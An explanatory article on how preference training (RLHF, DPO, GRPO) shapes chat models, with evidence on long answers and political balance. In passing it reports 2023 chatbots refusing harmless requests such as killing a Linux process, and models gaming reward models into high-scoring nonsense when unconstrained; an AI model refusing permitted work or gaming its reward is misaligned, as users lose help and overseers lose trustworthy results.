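# Why chat models trained on human preferences write long answers and balance contested political topics

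## How ratings train a chat model

A chat model is a language model trained to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of that training has relied on human ratings. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the model to write more answers like the ones the raters preferred. Chat models trained this way have tended to write longer answers than the models they started from. Many also set out several positions on contested political questions without choosing one.

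Suppose someone types "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" A model trained only to predict text might continue, "Obviously, and anyone who says otherwise has never had to live on it." The chat model that a developer builds from it might instead write four paragraphs, saying that some economists argue a higher minimum lifts families out of poverty, that others argue it puts low-skilled workers out of work, that much depends on the size of the increase, and that the answer ultimately depends on one's values. The chat model's answer is longer and more balanced, and these two changes may have different causes.

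### From text prediction to example answers

Training begins with a base model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Such a model often fails to answer a question at all. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from a base model called GPT-3. The researchers gave GPT-3 a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and it produced three more writing assignments. They chose that prompt to illustrate the problem, but the example is fair, because a list of assignments can plausibly follow an assignment even though it is useless to someone who wanted a story. The partisan one-liner about the minimum wage is likewise a likely continuation of the kind of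 page where that question appears.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and the SFT dataset covered roughly 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some written by the contractors. The model learns whatever the example answers have in common, including their usual length and how they handle politics.

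### Ratings and the reward model

In the next step, the developer has the model write several answers to the same prompt and asks a rater to compare them. Nathan Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on this kind of training, says a core reason this works is that writing a good answer takes much more effort than recognizing one. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, on about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Preference data consists of such pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

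Lambert notes that the winning answer in a pair may not be good, since the rater only judged it better than the other. Training usually discards the strength of the preference too. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, raters marked their choice on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but training used only which answer won.

Pairs alone cannot steer a model through millions of new answers that no one has compared. So the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

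P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Suppose the balanced answer about the minimum wage scores 2.5 and the one-liner scores 1.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the balanced answer is about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102.5 and 101.5 would give the same 73%.

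The developer trains the reward model by adjusting it to assign the highest probability it can to the choices raters made. Each pair of answers adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the balanced answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the one-liner, so wrong predictions change the scores more than correct ones do.

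### What the policy learns to maximize

The last step changes the chat model itself, called the policy at this stage. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. This is the "reinforcement learning" in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The raters' opinions reach the policy only through the reward model during this step. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts in this step, none of which had human labels.

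Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of this step in its standard form:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x))

The prompt is x and the answer is y. The policy is π, and π_ref is the reference model, normally the SFT model that the policy started from. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. It is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models are identical. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty.

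The penalty is there because the reward model is only reliable on answers like those it learned from. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which language models trained without such a penalty often ended up writing nonsense that still scored well.

This objective has an exact solution:

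π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula divides an answer's reward by β, takes the exponential, and multiplies the result by the probability that the reference model gave to the answer. Z(x) then rescales these values so that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. This solution is the target of training, though a real run only approaches it.

Suppose the SFT model writes the one-liner four times as often as the balanced answer, and the balanced answer again scores one point more. With β at 1, the exponential multiplies the odds of the balanced answer by about 2.7, so the one-liner is only about one and a half times as common. With β at 0.5, the multiplier is 7.4, and the balanced answer is nearly twice as common as the one-liner. The multiplier of 2.7 equals the raters' odds of preferring the balanced answer, 73 to 27. At β = 1, the policy's odds always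 shift towards the preferred answer by a factor equal to the raters' odds, and at any smaller β they shift by more.

The objective has no term for length or politics, so the model's long answers and political balance must come from r, the reference model, or the way a particular algorithm carries out the optimization. But the objective does affect how strongly a preference shows up in the finished model. Because the reward is in an exponent, even a slight reward for each extra sentence can add up to a large change.

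### Shortcuts, AI raters and checkable answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Rearranging that solution gives the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, and Z(x) cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO can therefore train directly on the pairs, making each winner more likely and each loser less likely relative to the reference model, without the policy having to write new answers during training.

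*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of answers, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the training signals are +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO does not need the extra network that PPO, the older algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, uses to estimate the expected score. That network is often about as large as the policy.

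GRPO is now common in training that involves no preferences. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a setup in which a program compares each answer with a known correct one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with software tools, also scores answers by rule and drops the KL penalty. The exponential formula above doesn't describe a model trained without that penalty, because nothing in the objective ties the model to a reference model.

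Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip them and have an AI model compare the answers instead. No one outside the leading companies knows how much of each goes into the latest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes post-training (everything after the first pass of text prediction) as aimed at the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. It lists "preference selection" among crowd workers' tasks, but those passages don't state how much weight the workers' choices carry. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training section for the models that followed in November.

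People still call all of this "RLHF", which can be misleading. A program that checks algebra doesn't assess answers about the minimum wage, so if a current model balances its political answers, the cause probably lies in another part of its training. Practice on algebra could well change how long its answers are, though.

### Where a habit could enter

"RLHF makes models long-winded" could mean that the objective and algorithm produce long answers almost regardless of the ratings. It could also mean that the ratings, instructions and example answers developers happened to use favoured length, and training reproduced that preference. In principle, one can tell these apart by changing the data while keeping the objective and algorithm fixed. A habit came from the data if it disappears, and from the objective or algorithm if it survives every reasonable choice of data.

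In 2023, several chat models refused harmless requests, including a question about how to "kill" a Linux process, the ordinary term for stopping a program. Lambert argues in *Over Optimization* that the training method and the developers' guidelines for the data together set the balance between caution and usefulness. Lambert therefore calls it inaccurate to blame the method, as many people did when they attributed the refusals to "too much RLHF". Refusals later became less common while RLHF stayed in use. That fits Lambert's account, though developers changed a good deal else in those years.

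Length and political balance may or may not follow the same pattern. There are six places where either could get in:

- The example answers may already be long or balanced, in which case supervised fine-tuning copies the habit before anyone has rated anything.
- Raters may simply like such answers. Lambert counts verbosity among the biases in preference data that can pass into the finished model.
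- The developer may have told raters to favour them. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on easy questions: asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it began by explaining that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their own instructions, which told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a readiness to admit uncertainty. They did not establish it, and a year later Casper and colleagues reported that there was still no public research on how the wording of such instructions affects models.
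- The reward model may misread the ratings. Many different ways of scoring fit the same set of comparisons. If raters like thorough answers and thorough answers tend to be long, the reward model may end up giving points for length itself. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from about 72% of the time, which leaves plenty of room for errors that all lean the same way.
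- The algorithm's arithmetic may treat long and short answers differently even when their rewards are equal. The original GRPO formula, for instance, divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens.
- The reward model pools many raters into one score. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates between 63% and 77% in earlier projects, and note that the usual methods treat the disagreement as noise. A split of 73 to 27 may mean that every rater leans mildly one way, or that two camps want opposite things. The score comes out the same, and an answer that neither camp dislikes may beat one that half the raters love.

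Example answers, raters' tastes and raters' instructions count as data in the ordinary sense, since a developer can replace any of them without changing the mathematics. The algorithm's arithmetic counts as part of the objective. Reward-model errors are harder to classify, because they depend both on what the comparisons contain and on how the reward model generalizes from them. Pooling raters' judgments is even harder to classify, because the disagreement comes from the raters, but the method reduces it to a single number, and collecting more ratings from the same people would not change that.

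## How long and how balanced the answers are

By 2023, researchers had reported that preference tuning made answers longer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers from that year, including the one that introduced DPO, for the observation that DPO can lengthen answers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), which is mainly about models that read images as well as text, summarizes the evidence on RLHF as showing that most of the apparent improvement over SFT in chat came from length rather than content.

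Such comparisons require both a tuned model and the version it started from. Developers seldom release the intermediate versions of their commercial models, so recent figures mostly compare finished models with one another. These figures can show whether the habit persists, but not which stage of training caused it.

### Answer length since 2023

Borisov and colleagues built a test called YapBench from 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. In 126 of them the user asks for a simple fact ("Who wrote 1984?"), and in 118 for a single line of code. The other 60 are so vague or empty that the sensible reply is to ask what the user wants. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was still correct and clear, then counted how many characters a model wrote beyond that length. A model that answers the question about 1984 with just "George Orwell" scores zero on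 that prompt. The overall score is the average of the model's median scores on the three groups of prompts.

They ran 76 models at the end of 2025, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer normally places before the user's first message), and they left out any separately reported reasoning. Some of the results, in extra characters:

| Model | Overall | Unclear input | Simple fact | One line of code |
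|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 51 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 252.5 | 78.5 | 63 | 616 |
| GPT-4o | 167 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 540 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
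| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 |

On these prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote eleven times as much excess text as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the later GPT-5.2 wrote about a third as much as GPT-4 Turbo. GLM, from the Chinese company Z.ai, went from the worst score to the fourth best between versions 4.5 and 4.7. Across the 57 models with a known release date, newer ones tended to be slightly wordier, but release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation (a correlation of 0.21).

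The amount of extra text also depended on the input. GPT-5 added almost nothing when asked for a simple fact or a line of code, but it wrote far more than GPT-4 Turbo when the input was unclear. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the number 42, mentioned the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow and the baseball player Jackie Robinson's shirt number.

Borisov and colleagues note that preference tuning of some kind is now routine for such models, yet their excess length ranges from 23 to more than 1,400 characters. Preference tuning alone therefore doesn't determine how long a model's answers are. Developers can evidently offset any push it gives toward longer answers, and the tersest model in the test, GPT-3.5 Turbo, dates from the same year as those early complaints about length. The prompts are a narrow sample, though, and a model that names the largest planet in one word may still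 write eight paragraphs about the minimum wage.

The growth is clearer on harder questions. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* gives 2025 figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Average output on benchmark questions grew about 2.2 times a year for ordinary models and about five times a year for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. At 2.2 times a year, a 200-word answer grows to nearly 1,000 words in two years. Some of the extra length is probably useful, because benchmark questions are often exam-style problems and a model with no separate reasoning stage has to do its working inside the answer. Simple factual questions, such as who wrote *1984*, need no working, which may be why the trend on YapBench is so much weaker.

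OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the May announcement of a new default model for ChatGPT, promised tighter, less verbose answers. Its figure of 30.2% fewer words compares two answers to a single question, from a user who wanted a coworker to "quit yapping", and doesn't measure the average reduction. OpenAI soon updated the model, and Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes release notes that promise "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses", so OpenAI apparently thought that some answers were still too long.

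The habit of writing long answers therefore now varies by model. When one line would answer a question, several leading models add little more, while others add hundreds of characters. Output on difficult questions has grown for almost all models.

### Two tests of political balance

Political balance is harder to measure than length. A balanced answer sets out more than one side and doesn't choose between them. Researchers could instead measure political lean, meaning a consistent tilt towards one side over many answers, or even-handedness, meaning how equally well the model treats matched requests from opposite sides. A model can be even-handed without giving balanced answers. For example, it might write a strong case for a higher minimum wage for one user and an equally strong case against it for the next.

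In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put political questions to six chatbots and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 and xAI's Grok 4.3 fell between them. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments half the time.

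The samples were small. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a LessWrong essay that reports a partial rerun of the test, mentions 180 labelled answers, or 30 per model. Claude's 43% left-only and Grok's 40% therefore differ by one answer, and each figure has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* calls Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced" of the six chatbots, although Grok gave both sides in only 27% of its answers. Grok looks balanced because its left-only answers (40%) and right-only answers (33%) nearly cancel out, which doesn't much help someone who asks one question and gets one side.

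*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a Swedish study published that September, tested models on pieces of writing instead of opinions. It used 97 proposals from three popular online voting guides, such as introducing a third legal gender, and added ten of its own. Each of the 107 proposals was combined with 77 writing tasks, including speeches, opinion pieces and policy briefs, and each combination had a neutral version, one for the proposal and one against it. Six models received 24,717 prompts each, or 148,302 in all, and returned 146,350 usable texts. Another model labelled each text as entirely for, mostly for, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, entirely against, or a refusal.

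The first three columns of the table below give shares of answers in the *Post* test. The last two give the number of Swedish issues, out of 107, on which at least half of the texts the model wrote from a neutral prompt were neutral or entirely supportive.

| Developer | Both sides | Left only | Right only | Issues: neutral | Issues: entirely supportive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 93% | 7% | 0% | 43 | 27 |
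| Anthropic | 57% | 43% | 0% | 31 | 21 |
| Gab | 47% | 50% | 3% | – | – |
| xAI | 27% | 40% | 33% | 9 | 50 |
| DeepSeek | 23% | 70% | 7% | 11 | 38 |
| OpenAI | 17% | 80% | 3% | 77 | 2 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 22 | 31 |

"Supportive" in the Swedish columns means agreement with a proposal as worded, and the proposals point in different political directions, so Grok's 50 is not a count of left-wing or right-wing positions. No model wrote mostly opposing text on any issue, which may be partly because of the prompts. One example of a neutral prompt, in English translation, asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which favours a supportive answer. The "neutral" label for the models' text also covers descriptive or unclear text, and the researchers had not finished checking the labels against human judgments.

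### Why the same model can look balanced and one-sided

OpenAI comes last for balance in the *Post* test and first in the Swedish one. A change of model can't explain much of that difference, because the two tests probably used the same model or close relatives. The *Post* tested GPT-5.5. Bruinsma and colleagues tested the 5 May 2026 version of the model that OpenAI offers programmers as "chat-latest", and OpenAI gave that name to GPT-5.5 Instant on the same day.

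The instructions were very different, however. The *Post* told the chatbots to write no more than 30 words, according to *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, which quotes the full system prompt. The *Post* also asked for ninth-grade language and told the model not to use the first person or give "the essay" a title. The Swedish team allowed about 1,000 tokens, enough for several hundred words.

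The essay's author put the *Post*'s questions to two of the models again and removed the restrictions step by step. With the *Post*'s own instructions, the results were close to the original ones. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments then fell at each step:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
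| Rerun without any system prompt | 34% | 9% |
| The same, without "fringe" questions | 16% | 0% |

The last row depends on a judgment about which questions are fair. The author kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. That removed questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Someone who thinks a chatbot should give the case for conquest when asked, as Gemini did, would keep those questions. But the fall from 80% to 34% happened with the questions unchanged, so it doesn't depend on that choice.

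The author wanted to rebut the *Post*, and used OpenAI and Anthropic models to score answers from the same two companies' models. Still, the main judge's labels matched the *Post*'s on 178 of the 180 original answers, so lenient scoring is unlikely to explain the drop.

It's less clear why the rest of the system prompt mattered so much. The sentence about the title seemed to have more effect than the ninth-grade language, perhaps because the word "essay" invites a piece that argues for one side. This is only a guess, because the differences between individual sentences were within the margin of error.

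A word limit makes balance harder but not impossible, since Gemini nearly always fitted both sides into 30 words. Format also doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were in both tests, and neither often gave balanced answers in either test, even with room for several hundred words.

Neutral text was also only a default in the Swedish study. All six models usually argued one side when the prompt asked them to, doing so in 83% to 93% of the texts requested for a proposal and 97% to 99% of those requested against one. The OpenAI model that wrote neutral text on most issues would argue against the same proposals when asked.

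Other tests leave no room for balance. Researchers often give chatbots the Political Compass Test, which asks how strongly the respondent agrees or disagrees with each of 62 statements. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* used tests of this kind but called them an imperfect proxy that oversimplifies issue-specific views. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish study from early 2026 in which researchers asked models from several companies to take positions on statements from quizzes for election candidates. In such tests, a model that would normally write four careful paragraphs on the minimum wage has to pick a side. Its answers give some evidence of which side it takes when forced to choose, but no evidence of how often it takes sides when a user simply asks a question.

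### Wars, shutdowns and revolutions

Most of this research concerns policy questions. Questions about contested events are harder to score, because part of the answer may be settled. Whether a massacre took place and how many votes each candidate received in a disputed election are matters of evidence, and giving both sides equal room can mislead. Whether a war was justified is closer to a policy question, since people can agree on every fact and still disagree.

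Two of the ten topics in *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) concerned historical events: whether the Second World War was a justified conflict and whether the French Revolution harmed society overall. Each prompt stated the user's belief, asked a question about it and ended by telling the model to answer yes or no and explain briefly. Some prompts also told it to support or challenge the user's view. The researchers collected 14,400 answers from six models.

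The share of those answers that avoided a yes or no, including refusals, ranged from zero to 11% across topics, models and settings, and was usually zero. The models avoided a verdict most noticeably on abortion and LGBT rights, so they were not especially cautious about the two historical events. Gemini 3 Pro, a close predecessor of the model that gave both sides in 93% of its answers to the *Post*, declined to choose in fewer than 8% of its answers here.

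The verdicts weren't very stable either. When a prompt told the model to support or challenge the user's view of the French Revolution, 84% of the answers took the side the prompt called for, the highest share for any of the ten topics. A yes-or-no format can therefore produce a firm opinion about history that would have been the opposite for a different user.

The conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked for a one-word answer on whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for that year's government shutdown. It defended the wording as entirely neutral. The wording is neutral between the parties, but a one-word answer can blame only one of them. The group also complained that an answer about the peace deal between Israel and Hamas listed several other actors before mentioning Donald Trump. Spreading the credit could be biased, or it could be a balanced way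 to describe an event with many participants. Deciding which requires a view on how much credit each participant deserved.

Researchers seem to have measured answers about policy much more than answers about disputed elections and historical crimes. The policy results may not apply to those topics, especially where a balanced answer would be wrong.

### What the developers measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their own tests of political bias. They have a commercial reason to care, since users in research that the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes found neutrally worded answers less biased and more trustworthy. The companies' scores look far better than the *Post*'s, partly because the tests measure different things.

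Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair covers the same topic from opposing political perspectives. One prompt might ask for an argument in favour of Democratic healthcare policy, and the other for an argument in favour of Republican policy. A grader model compares the two answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

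Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic designed the test, used a Claude model as the main grader and gave Claude its usual system prompt, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Even so, two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude, and GPT-5's grades for even-handedness matched the Claude grader's in 92% of the individual cases that both graded.

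The same test separately measures whether an answer acknowledges opposing views, which is closer to balance. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35% and Llama 4 in 31%. Sonnet and Llama were close on this measure, although Sonnet was far more even-handed. The low figures are unsurprising because many of the prompts ask for a persuasive essay or a one-sided argument. A model could score 100% for even-handedness without writing a single balanced answer.

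Newer scores have barely changed. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, April 2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. With scores this close to 100%, the test no longer separates the best models very well.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), from October of that year, starts with about 100 topics and asks about each in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The strongly conservative version declares that the country is "being invaded" and asks why the military isn't making the borders safer. A grader model looks for five kinds of bias:

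- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side and neglecting another when the user hasn't asked for one side
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The grader combines these into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Answers to neutral questions were close to neutral. Strongly worded questions led to more biased answers, and liberal ones had a larger effect than conservative ones. The bias was often one-sided coverage or an opinion in the model's own voice.

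OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That percentage is of all answers, including recipes and code, so it could be tiny even if a large share of the political answers were one-sided.

### Answers that give both sides and still lean

None of these tests compared a finished chat model with its base model, so they don't show whether training added the balance. But we can use them to investigate whether balancing an answer removes its political lean.

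The models in the *Post* rerun often gave arguments from both sides and still favored one. The *Post* asked only whether an answer contained arguments from both sides, so an answer could recommend one side and still count as balanced. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* scored the answers again under stricter rules, without the system prompt or the fringe questions. About 79% of GPT-5.5's answers gave right-leaning arguments substantive treatment, but 73% showed at least some preference for the left-leaning side, so at least half must have done both. Most of the lean was mild, and the judges placed only about 11% of the answers solidly on the left. Claude Opus 4.8 leaned left in about 30% of its answers, and all of those also gave right-leaning arguments substantive treatment.

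The Swedish results show a political lean less clearly. All six models came out closest to the centre-left Social Democrats on average, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically reliable for any model. Although Grok's average was also closest to the Social Democrats, it was much more conservative than the other models on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 to +2, it scored 1.2 for requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged almost exactly zero.

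Some of the leaning answers in the rerun chose a side, so they were not balanced in the strict sense. Other answers can lean without choosing one. For example, an answer about the minimum wage might give each side two paragraphs and leave the decision to the reader, but cite named studies for one side and use vague phrases like "some critics worry" for the other.

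## Why human raters choose longer answers

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it listed wordiness among the model's faults and gave two causes (OpenAI, 2022). The first was in the training data, because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". The second was over-optimization, a problem in how training uses the raters' choices. It means training a chat model so hard on a reward model's score that the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving.

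OpenAI gave no figures, and the word "look" leaves the main question open. If the longer answers really were more comprehensive, the trainers were doing their job. At least three things could lead a rater to choose the longer answer:

- It may contain more of what the user asked for. An answer about the minimum wage that covers both jobs and prices is more useful than one that covers only jobs, and it takes more words.
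- The rater may be unable to check the content and take length as a sign of effort. Few raters know the research on minimum wages, but anyone can see that one answer has four paragraphs and the other has one.
- Rating an answer differs from using it. A rater only has to pick a winner, while a user has to find the sentence they needed, and then do the same for the next question.

Raters' preference for longer answers is sensible if those answers contain more information, but it's a mistake if raters are judging by length because they can't check facts. If ratings leave out the time and effort of reading, the raters may be judging correctly, but the developer has asked them the wrong question.

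### How much length counts in a vote

Longer answers win more often. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service that occasionally shows users two answers and asks them to pick the better one or call a tie. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

These figures don't show how much of the advantage comes from length itself, because the models that write more may also be better models. Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, has the same problem. It ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, using one score for each model instead of one for each answer. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group behind the site, added a correction called style control. In its simplest form, the method in LMSYS's *Does style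 matter?* (2024) is:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B + γ · d)

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' scores, and d is the difference in length between their answers, divided by their combined length and put on a standard scale. Because of the division, twenty extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (a ratio of 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The regression estimates γ, the weight on length, from the votes.

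The regression can separate the effect of length from the quality of the model because each model's answers vary in length. Suppose a model beats a rival 70% of the time when its answer is longer and 50% of the time when its answer is shorter. The models are the same in both cases, so the regression attributes the gap to length and raises the length coefficient, γ. If the model won 60% of the time either way, the regression would attribute its success to the model's own score. Ranking the models by these scores alone estimates how they would compare if their answers were equally long.

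LMSYS estimated the weight on length, γ, at 0.249, so between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time. The weights on lists, headers and bold text were all 0.031 or less. When LMSYS left length out of the equation, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for the longer answers that contain them. When LMSYS controlled for all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

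A more recent paper, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), found a smaller effect in about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. An answer longer by one standard deviation had 8.3% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into roughly 52 to 48. Bold text was associated with a slightly larger increase in the odds, 11%. The two arenas' figures aren't directly comparable, because the French analysis used absolute differences in length and adjusted for vocabulary and sentence structure.

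Even small preferences can change the order of a leaderboard when the models' scores are close. On Compar:IA's public ranking in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

Neither analysis proves that length caused the wins. A model that works through a hard problem step by step will write more and be right more often, as LMSYS acknowledges, and the regression attributes some of the effect of being right to length. The method also needs both long and short answers from every model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this problem about a similar correction for AlpacaEval, a test with an AI judge. If a model's answers are nearly always long, the data contain too few short ones to estimate how well its short answers would do.

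### Longer answers with the same content

An experiment can avoid this problem by changing the length and leaving the content alone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer with instructions to make it longer and change nothing else, and then shortened the long version. Three people compared each pair of rewritten versions, and the majority decided. Because both versions had been rewritten, any side effect of rewriting should have affected both.

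When the extra words in the longer version added little, people chose it only 33.7% of the time. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data, chose it 60.1% of the time on average.

This is good evidence that raters usually want the content that comes with length. But the researchers' own example shows how hard it is to lengthen an answer without changing anything else. The short answer says in ten words that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one uses 41 words, adds a few details such as 30 minutes of jogging a day, and replaces stronger muscles with "muscular fortification". A rater might reject it for its style as much as for its length.

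The raters also disagreed often. The published agreement rate implies that all three made the same choice on only 14 of the 89 pairs with a clear winner. That is fewer than one in six, when choosing at random would produce agreement one time in four. The majority's preference for the shorter version is probably real, since the longer version's 33.7% is well below half even with a margin of error of about ten points. But a developer who collected one rating per pair, as many do, would get very noisy data about padding.

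Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the same kind of test on other features. When the altered version turned prose into a list, reward models scored it higher 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. People chose versions with added jargon only 20.9% of the time. So raters would reward an answer for its appearance if the change made it easier to read.

The French votes also suggest that content matters. Among answers shorter than the median, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with only 6.3% among longer answers. Another sentence is more likely to supply something missing from a two-sentence answer than from a thousand-word one. But the effect of merely seeming to show more effort could also shrink as answers get longer, so this pattern doesn't prove that content matters.

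Zilinskas and colleagues compared rankings with and without corrections for style against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The uncorrected ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the index. Correcting for formatting lowered this to 0.703, and correcting for formatting, length and language together lowered it to 0.635. If the preference for length and formatting were purely a mistake, one might expect the corrections to raise the correlation. The difference between 0.717 and 0.703 is well within the margin of error, and benchmark scores are a doubtful standard for everyday chat, but the comparison doesn't support the view that these corrections make the ranking more accurate.

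### When raters can't check the content

Raters are known to miss factual errors. In Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, crowd workers, experts and language models compared answers with deliberate flaws, and they tended to rate answers containing factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Anyone can see that an answer is short, but spotting a false statement takes knowledge or time. The short answers may also have left out something important, in which case marking them down was partly fair.

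Scale AI also found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, even after controlling for length and formatting. The company suggests that users may associate a longer wait with deeper thought. Because the wait adds nothing to the text, this is fairly direct evidence that people respond to signs of effort. But if a model spends longer on questions where extra thought helps, users could also prefer slower answers because they are better.

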